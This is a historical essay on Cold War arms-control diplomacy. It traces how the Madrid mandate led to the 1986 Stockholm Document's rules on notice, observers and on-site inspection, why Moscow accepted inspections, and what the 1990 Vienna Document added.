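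The states settled the dispute over the zone by leaving out North America and limiting how the measures applied at sea. The measures would cover the sea area and air space adjoining Europe, and a footnote added the adjoining ocean. Activities there would count only if they affected European security and were part of activities in Europe that the states had agreed to notify. The ships in a landing exercise on the Norwegian coast could therefore fall under the rules, but a purely naval exercise in the Atlantic would remain exempt. The Soviet Union had demanded far more in exchange for including its territory up to the Urals.

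A further clause ensured that the new zone included every area the Final Act already covered. The states also postponed disarmament, although it was part of the conference's title. A later follow-up meeting would assess Stockholm's results and consider whether to extend the mandate.

According to Kosaka, the mandate mostly reflected the French draft. The West had therefore secured most of the text it wanted, but the states had agreed only on what kind of measures to negotiate. At Stockholm, any government could still block a particular threshold or form of verification.

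### The trade with human rights

The West had insisted throughout that progress on military security be balanced by progress on human rights. This linkage gave Western governments leverage, because Moscow wanted a major security conference more than anything else on the agenda. According to Fry, the Soviet Union also used linkage, refusing for most of the Madrid meeting to agree on a date for the next follow-up meeting unless Madrid produced the conference.

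In return for the conference, the Soviet Union accepted meetings of experts on human rights, in Ottawa in 1985, and on human contacts, in Bern in 1986. The states also promised to decide applications for family reunification and marriage within six months and to reduce emigration fees. They reaffirmed the individual's right "to know and act upon" his rights and promised to do what was necessary to ensure it. These commitments supported the monitoring groups without naming them.

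The states also promised that workers could freely establish and join trade unions, a direct response to the suppression of Solidarity. They added in the same paragraph that workers and unions would exercise these rights "in compliance with the law of the State", which Poland's government could cite to defend its recent ban on Solidarity. Western delegates failed to obtain a ban on jamming foreign radio broadcasts or a rule against expelling journalists for what they wrote.

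Soviet practice became harsher while diplomats negotiated these promises. The Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe counted more than 500 people whom the Soviet authorities imprisoned during the Madrid meeting for activities connected with the Helsinki goals. Soviet Jewish emigration fell from 51,320 people in 1979 to 1,314 in 1983. The linkage probably explains why the two sets of promises appeared in one document, but it did not yet improve the treatment of Soviet citizens. It had also set back the military talks at Belgrade by giving the West a reason to refuse a military working group.

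### What the calendar of meetings contributed

The follow-up meetings made it easy to keep asking for stronger measures, because delegates could criticise a government's record without the unanimous consent needed to adopt a new rule. Soviet delegates could block changes to the Final Act, as they did at Belgrade, but not discussion of its defects.

Fixed dates also made governments prepare. The Nine and NATO endorsed the French conference about a year before Madrid, and NATO's 1979 study was part of the preparation for that meeting. In a document of 19 October 1979, published in the Bukovsky Archive's *US & CSCE Conference* (2021), a propaganda department of the Soviet Central Committee recommended that the country's missions abroad gather more information about American intentions at Madrid.

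The Polish crisis is the best evidence that the schedule of meetings mattered. In March 1982 the delegations could suspend their talks without ending them because they agreed on a month to return. Western governments came back in November to the same meeting and an existing draft, although Poland's rulers had not met their conditions. Opening new negotiations then would have been much harder to defend at home.

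But Belgrade had offered the same opportunity to review and propose, and it produced no military measure. Between the two meetings, France proposed a plan that offered Moscow something, and NATO's planned missile deployment gave Moscow a reason to want a conference soon. Fry reports that in 1983 both West Germany and the Soviet Union wanted the conference as early as possible. Each believed it would help with its own aims on the missiles due that autumn, though those aims were opposed. The deployment date may have done more to end the bargaining than the CSCE's own timetable.

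The follow-up meetings alone would probably not have produced a mandate. Their continuation was not guaranteed, because each one needed the consent of governments that might prefer to stop. The Soviet Union agreed to the next meeting, in Vienna in November 1986, only after securing the conference it wanted in Stockholm.

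## What did the Stockholm Document require, and how did its inspections work?

Under the Madrid mandate, the Stockholm conference had to end on 19 September 1986. According to the U.S. Department of State, the delegates needed more time, so they stopped the conference clock that evening and adopted their text on 22 September. The measures took effect on 1 January 1987.

The Stockholm Document begins with a long pledge not to threaten or use force, which Moscow had wanted. Western delegates added their own themes to it, including human rights and terrorism. The states also promised not to use force against any state, "irrespective of whether or not they maintain with that State relations of alliance". This contradicted the Brezhnev doctrine, under which the Soviet Union claimed a right to intervene in allied socialist countries. Robert Barry, who headed the American delegation, was sceptical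 of these generalities. In testimony published in the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe's *Implementation of the Helsinki Accords* (1986), he said he thought governments could realistically insist on compliance only with the specific military measures, which fill the rest of the document.

### Notice and observers

A government's duties grew with the size of the activity it planned.

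| Size of a land activity | What the state had to do |
|---|---|
| At least 13,000 troops or 300 battle tanks | Give notice 42 days ahead and list the activity in an annual calendar |
| At least 17,000 troops | Also invite observers from every other participating state |
| More than 40,000 troops | Cancel the activity unless it was in the calendar by 15 November of the year before |
| More than 75,000 troops | Cancel the activity unless the state had also announced it by 15 November one year earlier still |

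The copy of the document in the online archive CVCE gives 7,000 troops as the observer threshold, a misprint for 17,000.

The Stockholm Document nearly halved the Final Act's notification threshold, to 13,000 troops, and doubled its notice period. It also added a tank threshold, so that states had to give notice of some armoured forces with fewer troops. The rule applied only to forces organised as a division or as at least two brigades or regiments. Barry thought this condition made the rule easier to verify, presumably because observers can recognise a division more easily than they can count troops. States had to give notice of amphibious landings and parachute assaults involving at least 3,000 troops, and to invite observers if at least 5,000 took part.

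The Final Act had left notice of troop movements to each state's discretion. The Stockholm Document required a state to give notice when forces above the threshold arrived in the zone or gathered at a point within it, even if no exercise followed. The Soviet Union would now have had to give notice of divisions gathering near the Polish border.

The new zone extended to the Urals, so Moscow could also no longer use location to justify giving no notice of an exercise in the European part of the country. Barry wrote that the Soviet Union had given no notice of Zapad-81, an exercise of 100,000 troops, and had replied to American complaints that it took place outside the 250-kilometre strip. The Reagan administration's 1984 complaint was instead about information missing from a notice, so the American accounts conflict.

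Each notice had to list the numbers of troops, tanks, artillery pieces and helicopters, the number and type of divisions, and the dates and area of each phase. States still did not have to name the divisions. Western governments had routinely named theirs since 1975, but Barry could not get Moscow to accept this as a requirement.

The Stockholm Document did not fully close the loophole for simultaneous exercises, because the threshold still applied separately to each activity with its own operational command. But other governments could now send inspectors to check whether the exercises were really separate.

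The host of an activity above the observer threshold had to invite each of the other 34 states to send up to two observers. They could stay as long as the activity remained above the threshold. The host had to brief them daily, provide a map, show them the major combat units and, whenever possible, let them talk to commanders and troops. Observers could use their own binoculars once the host had examined and approved them.

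These details were a response to years of poor treatment of observers. In *Lessons Learned from the Process towards CSBMs and Disarmament in Europe*, Lundin (2019), who was a junior Swedish diplomat in those years, recalls a joke that CBM stood for "calorie building meals", because hosts fed their observers well and told them little. Even under the new rules, hosts drew up the programme, guided the observers around the area and could keep them out of restricted sites.

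### The exception for alerts

When an alert exercise came as a surprise to the troops themselves, a government had to notify the other states when the troops began it, rather than 42 days ahead. It had to invite observers only if the alert lasted more than 72 hours.

Western governments had asked for this exception for alerts, because an army that must announce its alerts six weeks ahead cannot practise responding to a surprise attack. According to Lundin, they also rejected a scheme that would have allowed larger exercises in return for earlier notice, because they wanted to be free to hold large alerts. When the commission asked Barry about loopholes in the document, he gave the alert exception as an example.

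A large force could therefore deploy without warning and still comply, as long as notice went out when the deployment began. The Stockholm Document did not specify whether its limits on the largest exercises also applied to alerts.

### Calendars and the limits on large exercises

By 15 November each year, every state had to send the others a calendar of its notifiable activities for the following year. For each activity, the calendar gave the purpose, area, expected number of troops and a 14-day period in which the activity would start. A state could add activities later, but these were to be "as few as possible". Governments could now compare a whole year's plans with what they saw and notice an exercise that was missing from the calendar. The plans also became public, and the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 1988) included the calendar for 1988 and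 the forecast for 1989.

The calendar worked as a constraining provision for the largest exercises. A government that wanted 80,000 troops in the field in September 1990 had to announce the plan by 15 November 1988, or it could not hold the exercise. A plan for 50,000 troops also had to be announced in November 1988, but a government that failed to do so could still hold the exercise if it put it in the calendar by 15 November 1989.

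The neutral and non-aligned states had wanted a ceiling on the size of exercises. The United States refused because a ceiling, like the one Moscow had proposed at Belgrade, would have constrained mainly NATO. The agreed rule set no maximum size, but a government that wanted to use an exercise of more than 75,000 troops as cover for an attack had to announce it at least thirteen months in advance or break the rules openly.

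### One inspection, hour by hour

The Stockholm Document allowed any state to request an inspection if it doubted that another was complying. Austria, for example, had no satellites, but it could request an inspection if its officials heard that several hundred tanks were gathering in western Czechoslovakia, where nobody had announced an exercise.

The deadlines run from when Austria sends its request to Prague. Austria must state its reasons and give the map co-ordinates of the area it wants to inspect, which can be as large as an army-level exercise requires. It must also say where its team would prefer to enter the country, where the inspection will begin, and whether the team will work from the ground, from the air or both. All the other states receive a copy of the request, so Czechoslovakia cannot keep it private.

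Prague has 24 hours to reply, and it must agree unless the annual limits on inspections have been reached. It must let the team into the country within 36 hours of the request and make sure the inspectors can reach the area without delay.

Austria may send up to four inspectors, who have diplomatic immunity and may split into two groups. They bring their own maps, cameras, binoculars and dictaphones. Czechoslovak officials accompany them, and Czechoslovakia provides food, lodging and cross-country vehicles. Once the inspectors reach the area, they have 48 hours to drive through or fly over it as often as they like. If they find Soviet tanks there as well as Czechoslovak ones, they may inspect both.

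The inspection lasts at most 48 hours. If Czechoslovakia uses all the time it is allowed, the inspection can end as late as three and a half days after the request, plus the travel time from the border. Austria then writes a report and sends it to all the other states.

Even if Czechoslovakia considered Austria's reasons absurd, a dispute over them could not "prevent or delay" the inspection. Otherwise, a government with something to hide could have started an argument and dispersed its tanks in the meantime. The CSCE also had no court or agency that could judge the reasons, and under the consensus rule Czechoslovakia could have blocked a decision by the 35 states. The requesting state therefore decided for itself whether its doubts justified an inspection. It still had to explain them to every other government, which made a frivolous request embarrassing.

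### What the host could refuse

No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one a year from the same state. NATO's sixteen members were therefore entitled to at most three inspections of Soviet territory a year between them, and fewer if a neutral state used one. A country's allies could also have used up its quota early in the year, allowing it to refuse all other inspections until the next year. Probably to prevent this, the conference chairman issued a statement in which the states agreed not to use alliance membership to get around the inspection system.

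The limit of three inspections a year applied to each country's territory, regardless of whose troops were there. An inspection of Soviet troops in East Germany counted toward East Germany's three, and the seven Warsaw Pact countries together had to accept up to 21 inspections a year.

Inspectors had no right to enter military installations, ships, aircraft or vehicles. They could count tanks in a field but could not look inside them or follow a division into its barracks. Hosts had to keep restricted areas few and small, and could not close off ground where notifiable activities might take place, except for small military installations.

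The delegates argued over aircraft until the last days of the conference. Western governments first wanted inspectors to use their own aircraft, then proposed aircraft from neutral states, but the Warsaw Pact insisted on those of the inspected state. On 17 September the *New York Times* reported that Washington was ready to concede. Barry told the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe that the leak was damaging, although he doubted that the West would have won the point even without it. The final text required the two states to agree on the aircraft, so the inspected state could insist on its own. In return, the inspectors chose the route, speed and altitude, could ask to leave the approved flight plan, and could check the aircraft's position on its navigation equipment. Barry still thought neutral aircraft would have made inspections from the air more credible.

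### What "politically binding" added

In paragraph 101 of the Stockholm Document, the states declared the new measures "politically binding" and set a date for them to come into force. A government could no longer defend its failure to give notice of a military activity by citing the "voluntary basis" of the 1975 Final Act.

The Stockholm Document was still not a treaty, and its wording reflected this. It called a breach of the ban on force "a violation of international law" but did not describe missing notices or refused inspections in similar terms.

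Barry told the commission that "politically binding" meant the states had solemnly undertaken to comply. If one did not, he said, the others could inspect, and if they proved a violation, they could suspend their own obligations under the document. Suspension was an American interpretation, since no paragraph provides for it. It would also have been awkward to use, because a government that stopped sending notices to punish one violator would have withheld them from 33 other states as well.

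A less dramatic clause, which may have been more useful, entitled each state to "timely clarification" from any other state about how that state was applying the measures. The Final Act had not required governments to answer such questions.

The commission also asked what would stop Moscow from committing a violation and accepting the political damage, as it had in 1981. "Nothing," Barry replied. He claimed only that the damage would now be greater and that the measures might affect Soviet decisions "at the margin".

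### The record from 1987 to 1990

Hansard (1988), the record of the British Parliament, records a defence minister's account of the first sixteen months under the Stockholm Document. In 1987 eight Warsaw Pact exercises and nine NATO exercises were large enough to require observers, and Britain sent observers to every one it was entitled to attend. The Pact had invited observers to only five manoeuvres in the first three and a half years of the Final Act. At the time of the minister's account, Finland had just become the first neutral or non-aligned country to host observers under the new rules.

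From 1987, Soviet and East German officers also attended the largest exercises in West Germany. Lundin, who was then at the Swedish embassy in Bonn, observed several of them. He writes that some of the Eastern officers had never visited a Western country or met Western soldiers. At one exercise, an East German colonel asked a West German tank soldier where he came from, and the soldier answered "drüben" ("over there"), meaning East Germany. Western commanders, too, were uneasy about foreign observers watching NATO practise the reinforcement of West Germany.

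Soviet diplomats resisted the right of inspection for most of the conference, but American inspectors went to the Soviet Union in August 1987, less than a year after Moscow agreed to admit them. By April 1988 the United States had inspected three Warsaw Pact exercises and Britain two, while the Soviet Union had inspected three NATO exercises and East Germany one. The minister told Parliament that no one had found evidence of non-compliance.

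Inspections then became more frequent. Hansard (1988) records that the Soviet Union carried out three inspections and received three in the nine months to December 1988. One of its teams spent 5 to 7 October in the south of England, the first Warsaw Pact inspection in Britain, according to Hansard (1989). Inspections cost little enough that a small country could also afford them. Britain spent about £12,000 on sending inspectors to Warsaw Pact exercises in 1987 and £39,300 in 1988, according to Hansard (1989).

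Schärli, who took part in the Stockholm negotiations, counted 18 inspections before new talks on the measures opened in Vienna in March 1989. The reports on all 18 suggested that governments had been willing to follow the rules. He also mentions occasional rumours that some inspections had not respected the spirit of the agreement. He may have meant that some hosts granted the required access but made the work difficult, although rumours are weak evidence of any particular fault.

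SIPRI (1989) concluded that states had followed the rules, including those on inspections, much better than one might have expected. In October 1989 a British minister told Parliament that Warsaw Pact exercises had complied with the Stockholm Document (Hansard, 1989). By December 1990 the British government regarded inspections as a routine part of a generally successful agreement (Hansard, 1990). None of these British answers mentions a refused inspection.

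Most of this evidence comes from Western governments, which had reason to look for Soviet violations and publicise any they found, so their favourable verdict is fairly convincing. But they reached it while relations between the alliances were improving quickly. In December 1988 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced that he would withdraw troops and tanks from Eastern Europe without waiting for a treaty. A government that was reducing its forces had little to hide from four inspectors, so its good record does not show how it would have behaved in a crisis.

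### Could three inspections a year detect an attack?

Critics could point out that three inspections a year leave a country unwatched most of the time. Even if each one lasted the full 48 hours, inspectors would spend only six days a year in the Soviet Union, in areas that covered a tiny part of its territory. The commission also asked Barry how far Soviet troops could get towards Budapest or Warsaw in the 36 hours before a team arrived.

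Barry answered that preparations for such an operation had taken well over 36 hours in Hungary in 1956, in Czechoslovakia in 1968 and around Poland in 1980–81. He claimed only that inspections would help deter an invasion, not that they would prevent one. *Accord at Stockholm*, an article published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* soon after the agreement, goes further, arguing that no state could now mass its forces without promptly having to account for them and admit inspectors, and that this reduced the risk of a surprise attack.

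Lundin accepts much of the criticism. He thinks there were too few inspections for their main value to be preventing surprise attacks. In his view, the breakthrough was one of principle, because by letting others check, governments showed that they intended to comply. Military leaders in several countries, not only the Soviet Union, had resisted on-site inspection, so accepting it was a real concession.

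Governments could rely on satellites, attachés and ordinary intelligence to detect suspicious troop activity, then use an inspection to check it. The critics are right that there were too few inspections to work as patrols, but inspectors did not have to discover the troops themselves. In a crisis like the Polish one, other states could have requested a total of twelve inspections a year in Poland, the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, each in an area where they already suspected something. That would probably have been enough to establish whether a large force was in the field, though not what its commanders intended to do with it.

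The right to inspect mattered most to countries without satellites. From 1987 a small neutral state could send its own officers to check an announced troop number it doubted, as American analysts had doubted the one for Kavkaz. A host had no valid excuse for refusing a request within the annual limits. Every other government would have known about a refusal within about a day and could have treated it as a warning.

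The timing of inspections was a more serious weakness than their number. A government that had already assembled its forces could call the activity an alert, send the required notice and agree to an inspection, then attack before the inspectors had finished.

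## Why did the Soviet Union accept inspections in 1986?

At the opening of the Stockholm conference in January 1984, Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko dismissed demands for on-site inspection as "an excuse to peek through the neighbor's fence". On 19 August 1986, Soviet ambassador Oleg Grinevsky told the conference that his government could agree to inspections. He added at a press conference that the Soviet Union would have to accept them until its quota ran out. Both men's remarks appear in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets OK Limited On-Site Inspections*.

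The Madrid mandate, which required only "adequate" verification, had not forced this on Moscow.

### Two lists with little in common

NATO governments proposed that states exchange information about their forces, forecast their military activities, give notice of them, invite observers, accept inspections and improve communication between governments. According to Kosaka, the Warsaw Pact proposed a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, a treaty on the non-use of force, a freeze and cuts in military spending, a ban on chemical weapons in Europe, nuclear-free zones, and an elaboration of the Final Act's measures. Only the last of these overlapped much with NATO's proposals. Kosaka thinks the Pact aimed most of its proposals at the American missiles then arriving in Western Europe.

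Soviet delegates had broken off the nuclear arms talks and the talks on forces in Central Europe because of those missiles. For a few weeks in early 1984, the Stockholm conference was the only East–West arms negotiation still running. Every government therefore wanted it to continue, but none had much reason to concede anything.

In April 1984 the foreign ministers of the European Communities supported discussing the non-use of force, which Moscow wanted, in exchange for concrete measures. Italy's foreign minister took the idea to Moscow, and West Germany's ambassador had already raised it in Washington. President Reagan made the same offer to the Soviet leader, Konstantin Chernenko, in a letter that month, and repeated it publicly in Dublin in June. The offer conceded little, since all 35 states had already renounced force in the Final Act.

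The delegations still spent the rest of the year arguing over procedure. In June, Sweden and Finland proposed two working groups so that delegates could discuss both subjects, but the Soviet delegation would not agree until December. Early in 1985 the Warsaw Pact finally proposed specific numbers, with 30 days' notice of exercises involving 20,000 or more troops. NATO wanted notice of activities involving more than 6,000 troops.

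### An outline in time for Geneva

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. *Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference* (Hotta, 2021) says that he wanted better international relations from the beginning but had no concrete plan, and that Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko continued much as before. In July Gorbachev replaced Gromyko with Eduard Shevardnadze. Shevardnadze had no diplomatic experience, so he relied heavily on his colleagues' views and gave negotiators abroad more discretion.

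That month Washington and Moscow announced a summit in Geneva for November. The American secretary of state, George Shultz, suggested that the Stockholm delegates start drafting so that the two leaders would have some progress to report. Shevardnadze agreed, judging that the Stockholm talks could move forward while the nuclear and Central European talks were stuck.

James Goodby, then the American ambassador to the conference, went to Moscow in September, and the two governments agreed on an outline for the final document. It would cover the non-use of force, notification and its verification, observers, and constraints such as annual plans of military activities. They left out subjects they saw no prospect of agreeing on, including the first use of nuclear weapons. All 35 states accepted the new working arrangements on 14 October. According to Kosaka, the superpowers had consulted their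 allies very little. Reagan and Gorbachev's joint statement at Geneva reported progress in only one arms negotiation, the one at Stockholm.

Moscow had therefore set aside most of its declaratory proposals ten months before it accepted inspections. The outline mentioned verification, but the two sides still disagreed about what the term meant.

### Gorbachev sets the ships aside

On 15 January 1986 Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. He also offered to postpone the dispute over independent naval activities (purely naval exercises) to a later stage of the talks.

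NATO planned to reinforce Europe by sea and did not want the rules to cover its fleets, which the Madrid mandate had already largely exempted. Gorbachev dropped the demand to include them, which he was unlikely to win, though it could have blocked an agreement until the deadline. The exemption also covered the Soviet navy, whose mock attacks in the Arctic particularly worried Norway, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Offer West Limited Flyovers of Maneuvers*. The Stockholm Document kept the exemption.

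Kosaka writes that the Soviet military led the preparation of the January proposal and meant it as propaganda, while Gorbachev took it more seriously. Reagan shared the aim of abolishing nuclear weapons but doubted that Moscow was serious about reductions. Relations worsened after American aircraft bombed Libya in April, and Moscow cancelled a meeting of the two foreign ministers. In late May the British ambassador in Stockholm, Michael Edes, reported that most diplomats put the chance of an agreement at 50:50 or less.

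Hotta finds a gap in these months between what Gorbachev announced and what Soviet diplomats did. Gorbachev seems to have noticed it himself. On 28 May he told senior officials and ambassadors at the foreign ministry that they now had to learn quickly how to turn ideas into concrete foreign-policy actions (Gorbachev 1986, *У переломной черты*, "At the Turning Point").

### The Politburo meeting of 26 June

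Four weeks later Gorbachev invited Grinevsky to a meeting of the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, to discuss strategy for Stockholm. This was a highly unusual invitation for an ambassador. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, opposed on-site inspection. Gorbachev sided with Grinevsky, and Soviet diplomats then began to hint that their government would accept it.

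Kosaka takes this account from Hotta's research and from a memoir that Grinevsky later wrote with Lynn Hansen, Barry's deputy in the American delegation. The memoir calls for some caution because Grinevsky won the argument he describes. Hotta also concludes that the KGB and the military opposed inspections, and that Gorbachev, Shevardnadze and the negotiator at the talks together overcame their opposition. Hotta describes a quiet war between the foreign ministry and the General Staff that led to improvised Soviet decisions and a negotiating position that was hard to follow.

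Notes by three Gorbachev aides, published in *В Политбюро ЦК КПСС…* ("In the Politburo"; Chernyaev, Medvedev and Shakhnazarov 2007), record some of the Politburo's discussions from this period. Chernyaev warns in the preface that the notes are not verbatim and usually leave out some of the agenda, so they are a better guide to the leadership's general worries that summer than to the exact terms of a dispute over inspectors.

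### From 19 August to the stopped clock

Grinevsky's offer of 19 August was narrower than the final agreement. He spoke of one or two mandatory inspections a year and wanted them to cover only notifiable activities, such as manoeuvres and transfers of troops. He rejected letting other states check every troop movement outside a garrison. But he no longer asked for a permanent consultative body, which Barry told the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe had earlier been Moscow's condition for inspections. NATO's defence ministries feared that such a body would hamper the alliance in a crisis.

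On 29 August Akhromeyev came to Stockholm and extended the offer to inspection from the air. Foreign inspectors could fly over manoeuvres on parts of the Kola Peninsula, home to much of the Soviet submarine fleet. They could not fly over bases and other restricted areas, and the aircraft and pilots had to be Soviet. According to the Los Angeles Times, Akhromeyev argued that foreign aircraft could carry equipment to spy on installations unrelated to the inspection.

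The West German delegate, Klaus Citron, suggested using aircraft from neutral states instead. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) reported that NATO governments feared a host might provide defective planes to thwart an inspection. Michael Freney, a Washington specialist on the two alliances, argued that a host that controlled radio communications could cut off inspectors before they warned anyone that an exercise had become an attack. But a senior State Department official had already said that the flights mattered more than who owned the aircraft, and Washington eventually settled for roughly that position.

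Soviet signals were contradictory. Shevardnadze met the Swiss foreign minister, Pierre Aubert, over the weekend of 6–7 September, and Swiss delegates said afterwards that Shevardnadze had accepted neutral aircraft. That same weekend, Grinevsky and his military adviser, General Viktor Tatarnikov, flew home for urgent consultations. Soviet delegates who stayed behind complained that they had made "one concession after another and obtained nothing in return", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Recalls Top Negotiators From Stockholm Security Talks*.

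The Warsaw Pact never agreed to neutral aircraft. Barry believed its delegates planned to refuse to draft anything on the proposal until the deadline passed. The Swiss may have misheard Shevardnadze, or the General Staff may have reversed him. The second explanation fits Hotta's account of two ministries improvising against each other, but it is a guess. West German diplomats then supplied deliberately vague wording under which the two states would choose the aircraft "by mutual agreement". This let both sides claim they had not given in.

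The delegates also disagreed about how to limit the number of inspections. Moscow wanted to cap how many each country had to receive, while NATO wanted to cap how many each could request. NATO would have gained from a limit on requests because it had sixteen members to the Warsaw Pact's seven. British and Soviet diplomats agreed to cap the number received, but at three a year rather than the one or two that Grinevsky had offered.

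Ambassadors from Britain, West Germany, Norway, the Soviet Union and Poland negotiated the last open item, the notification threshold. They agreed on 13,000 troops, halfway between the 20,000 the Warsaw Pact had proposed in early 1985 and NATO's 6,000. Delegates adopted the whole text on 22 September, with the conference clock still stopped at the 19th.

### What Western governments gave up

The Soviet delegates' complaint about one-sided concessions was understandable but wrong. NATO accepted a threshold more than twice the one it had wanted. It also dropped the exchange of military information, one of its original six measures. Western governments would therefore learn about Soviet divisions when they went on exercise, but would not be told where those divisions were normally stationed. The vague wording on aircraft also favoured the host state.

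The pledge on the non-use of force was a smaller concession, and Barry told the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe that the East lost interest in it as the drafting went on. But Western delegates did not get all the human-rights language they wanted.

Some Western governments had been ready to concede much more. On 17 June 1986 British officials finished a draft compromise that raised NATO's threshold to 10,000 and allowed for concessions on inspection. West Germany followed on 25 June with a draft that proposed stronger rules on observers instead of on-site inspection. The two governments combined their drafts, NATO endorsed the result by mid-July, and their ambassadors gave it to Grinevsky. According to Kosaka, even this package did not include on-site inspection.

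The West German draft reached London the day before the Politburo met. Gorbachev was moving towards inspections just as two of the most important Western governments were preparing to settle without them. This makes it hard to argue that the West simply insisted on inspections until Moscow gave in.

### Why Moscow moved

Barry did credit allied unity. He told the commission that the Soviet side had come to Stockholm hoping to divide the United States from Western Europe, and had failed. This plausibly explains why the nuclear and chemical proposals made no progress. But the allies were less united on inspections than he suggested. The United States treated them as indispensable, while Bonn and London looked for a way to avoid them.

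The British government worried that Washington would wreck the agreement. In May, at the Bern meeting on human contacts, the United States had vetoed a compromise at the last minute. On 9 September the British foreign secretary, Geoffrey Howe, told Shultz and the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, that this must not happen again in Stockholm. American insistence on inspections probably mattered more than alliance unity, because without that insistence Moscow could have accepted the European package and kept inspectors out.

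The Soviet economy was under pressure. According to notes by Chernyaev and colleagues, the prime minister, Nikolai Ryzhkov, told the Politburo on 11 July 1986 that the export price of oil had fallen from 172 roubles a tonne the previous autumn to 52, and would reach 40 that month. The loss came to 9 billion roubles, and the country's debt had risen from 7 to 11 billion dollars. At the same meeting Gorbachev reported that the French president, François Mitterrand, had confirmed that the Americans wanted to exhaust the Soviet Union through the arms race. The lost income and rising debt explain why Gorbachev wanted to spend less on weapons. But the Stockholm measures did not cut troops or tanks, so they could save money only indirectly, by leading to talks on actual reductions.

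The nuclear accident at Chernobyl in April 1986 may be another cause, because it showed the Soviet leaders how secrecy could harm them. *Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session* (Chernyaev 1986) records that, at a session on 3 July, Gorbachev complained that officials had kept everything about nuclear power secret from the party leadership. He also said that secrets about the accident would harm the Soviet Union. Hotta, however, argues that Chernobyl was not the decisive impetus for the agreement. The July session took place a week after Gorbachev had backed Grinevsky, so it cannot have caused that decision. The accident itself may have weakened the case for secrecy beforehand, but this is harder to show.

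There is better evidence that Gorbachev wanted an early success before larger negotiations. On 13 June he told the Politburo that work in Europe also influenced the United States, according to the Gorbachev Foundation's *Заседание Политбюро ЦК КПСС* (1986) ("Session of the Politburo"). In July a Soviet deputy foreign minister told officials in Washington that Moscow was willing to move on to the conference's second stage, on disarmament. In August Soviet officials openly lobbied for a quick agreement and hinted that it could make another summit easier to arrange. On 22 September, the day the states adopted the Stockholm Document, Gorbachev told colleagues that a meeting with Reagan in Reykjavik would be "very useful", according to Chernyaev's *Notes from the Politburo Session* (1986).

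Stockholm was the obvious place to seek such a success because it had a deadline and an agreed outline. A senior State Department official gave the Los Angeles Times much the same explanation at the time, saying that Gorbachev wanted broader disarmament talks and could not reach them without first settling the lesser issues in Stockholm. The official also thought Gorbachev wanted to avoid looking inflexible about verification.

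Gorbachev had wanted results from Stockholm since the summer of 1985, but Soviet diplomats offered no inspections for another year. A new leader and a useful deadline were not enough while the General Staff could block inspections. Hotta's explanation best accounts for this delay. Shevardnadze had given the negotiators more freedom, Grinevsky used it to press for inspections, and Gorbachev overruled the marshal who objected.

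Akhromeyev lost on the principle but kept several of his conditions, including closed bases and, in practice, the use of Soviet aircraft. He also announced part of the concession himself, which may have mattered. In 1975 the defence ministry had stalled over measures that diplomats apparently settled without its advisers. But after Akhromeyev, the country's most senior staff officer, defended inspections in front of 35 delegations in 1986, his subordinates would have found it much harder to obstruct the first inspectors.

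## What did the Vienna Documents add between 1990 and 2011?

When the Vienna follow-up meeting ended in January 1989, governments had two years of experience with the Stockholm measures. In their concluding document, the CSCE states called these measures "a substantial improvement and extension" of those in the Final Act and agreed that the confidence they created would "depend on the record of implementation". The states decided to resume the Stockholm conference's work under the same Madrid mandate, so delegates did not have to argue again about what kind of measures to negotiate.

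The new talks opened in Vienna on 9 March 1989. The states produced five editions of the Vienna Document, dated 1990, 1992, 1994, 1999 and 2011. Each edition repeated the rules still in force, added new ones and replaced the edition before it. Talks on cutting tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons also opened in Vienna in March 1989, but only NATO and Warsaw Pact members took part.

### 1990: armies in their barracks

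The CSCE states adopted the *Vienna Document 1990* on 17 November 1990. It kept the Stockholm thresholds for giving notice and inviting observers, and the limit of three inspections a year. Most of the new rules concerned forces at their home bases, where inspectors could not go under the Stockholm rules.

By 15 December each year, every state had to send the others a list of its land and air forces in the zone, down to brigade or regiment level, while warships remained exempt. For each land combat unit, the list gave the name, superior command, headquarters location, authorised peacetime strength, and numbers of tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery pieces and helicopters. States also had to report which new weapons they planned to deploy in the coming year, and to send their military budgets within two months of approving them.

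Western governments thus got the exchange of information they had given up at Stockholm. Each notice of an exercise also had to name the divisions and brigades taking part, which they had failed to obtain there too. Other governments could look up those units in the yearly list and see how far they had moved from home.

States accepted evaluation visits so that other states could check the lists. Each state had to accept one visit a year for every sixty units it reported, "or portion thereof", up to a maximum of fifteen. A state with 130 units had to accept three. No single government could use more than a fifth of another's quota, so a state with 600 units, which had to accept ten visits, had to accept at most two from the same country.

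The visiting government named the unit it wanted to see and gave five days' notice. Its team of two had up to twelve hours on a single working day. The commander or his deputy briefed them, and they could then see the unit's personnel and major weapons in their normal places, but not sensitive points or equipment. A host could declare units unavailable up to five times a year, for no more than 30 days in total. If the unit was away from its base, the host had to explain why and for how long, and the team could still visit the empty barracks.

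Five days' notice gave a commander time to prepare for a visit, but probably not to hide a large difference between the declared number of tanks and the real one. Limiting visits to active units left a more serious gap. States had to list units manned at 15 per cent of their combat strength or less, but did not have to open them to visits. In a statement attached to the text, the conference chairman recorded an understanding that further talks would find a solution for such units when states activated them for training.

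### Questions within 48 hours

A second addition dealt with activities that might alarm a neighbour without reaching any threshold. A government worried about "unusual and unscheduled" military activity outside normal peacetime locations could ask the state where it was happening for an explanation. The activity had to be "militarily significant", but the CSCE states did not specify how many troops that meant.

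A government that sent a request was entitled to a reply within 48 hours. If the reply did not satisfy it, it could ask for a meeting with the other state alone or with all the participating states, to be held within another 48 hours. All the other governments received the request and the reply. The states involved promised to send representatives to any meeting of all participants.

Unlike the right to "timely clarification" in the Stockholm Document, the new procedure set a deadline and covered activities that broke no rule. A government could use it to question an alert exercise on the day it began, or several small exercises near a border. But the meeting could not order anyone to stop, and nobody could compel the responding state to tell the truth.

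The Conflict Prevention Centre, a small new CSCE office in Vienna, hosted such meetings and a yearly review of how states were applying the measures, first held in 1991. Governments no longer had to negotiate whether to hold another review, but they still had to agree on its agenda and dates. The measures now had a permanent institution, but it had no authority to interpret the rules or judge disputes.

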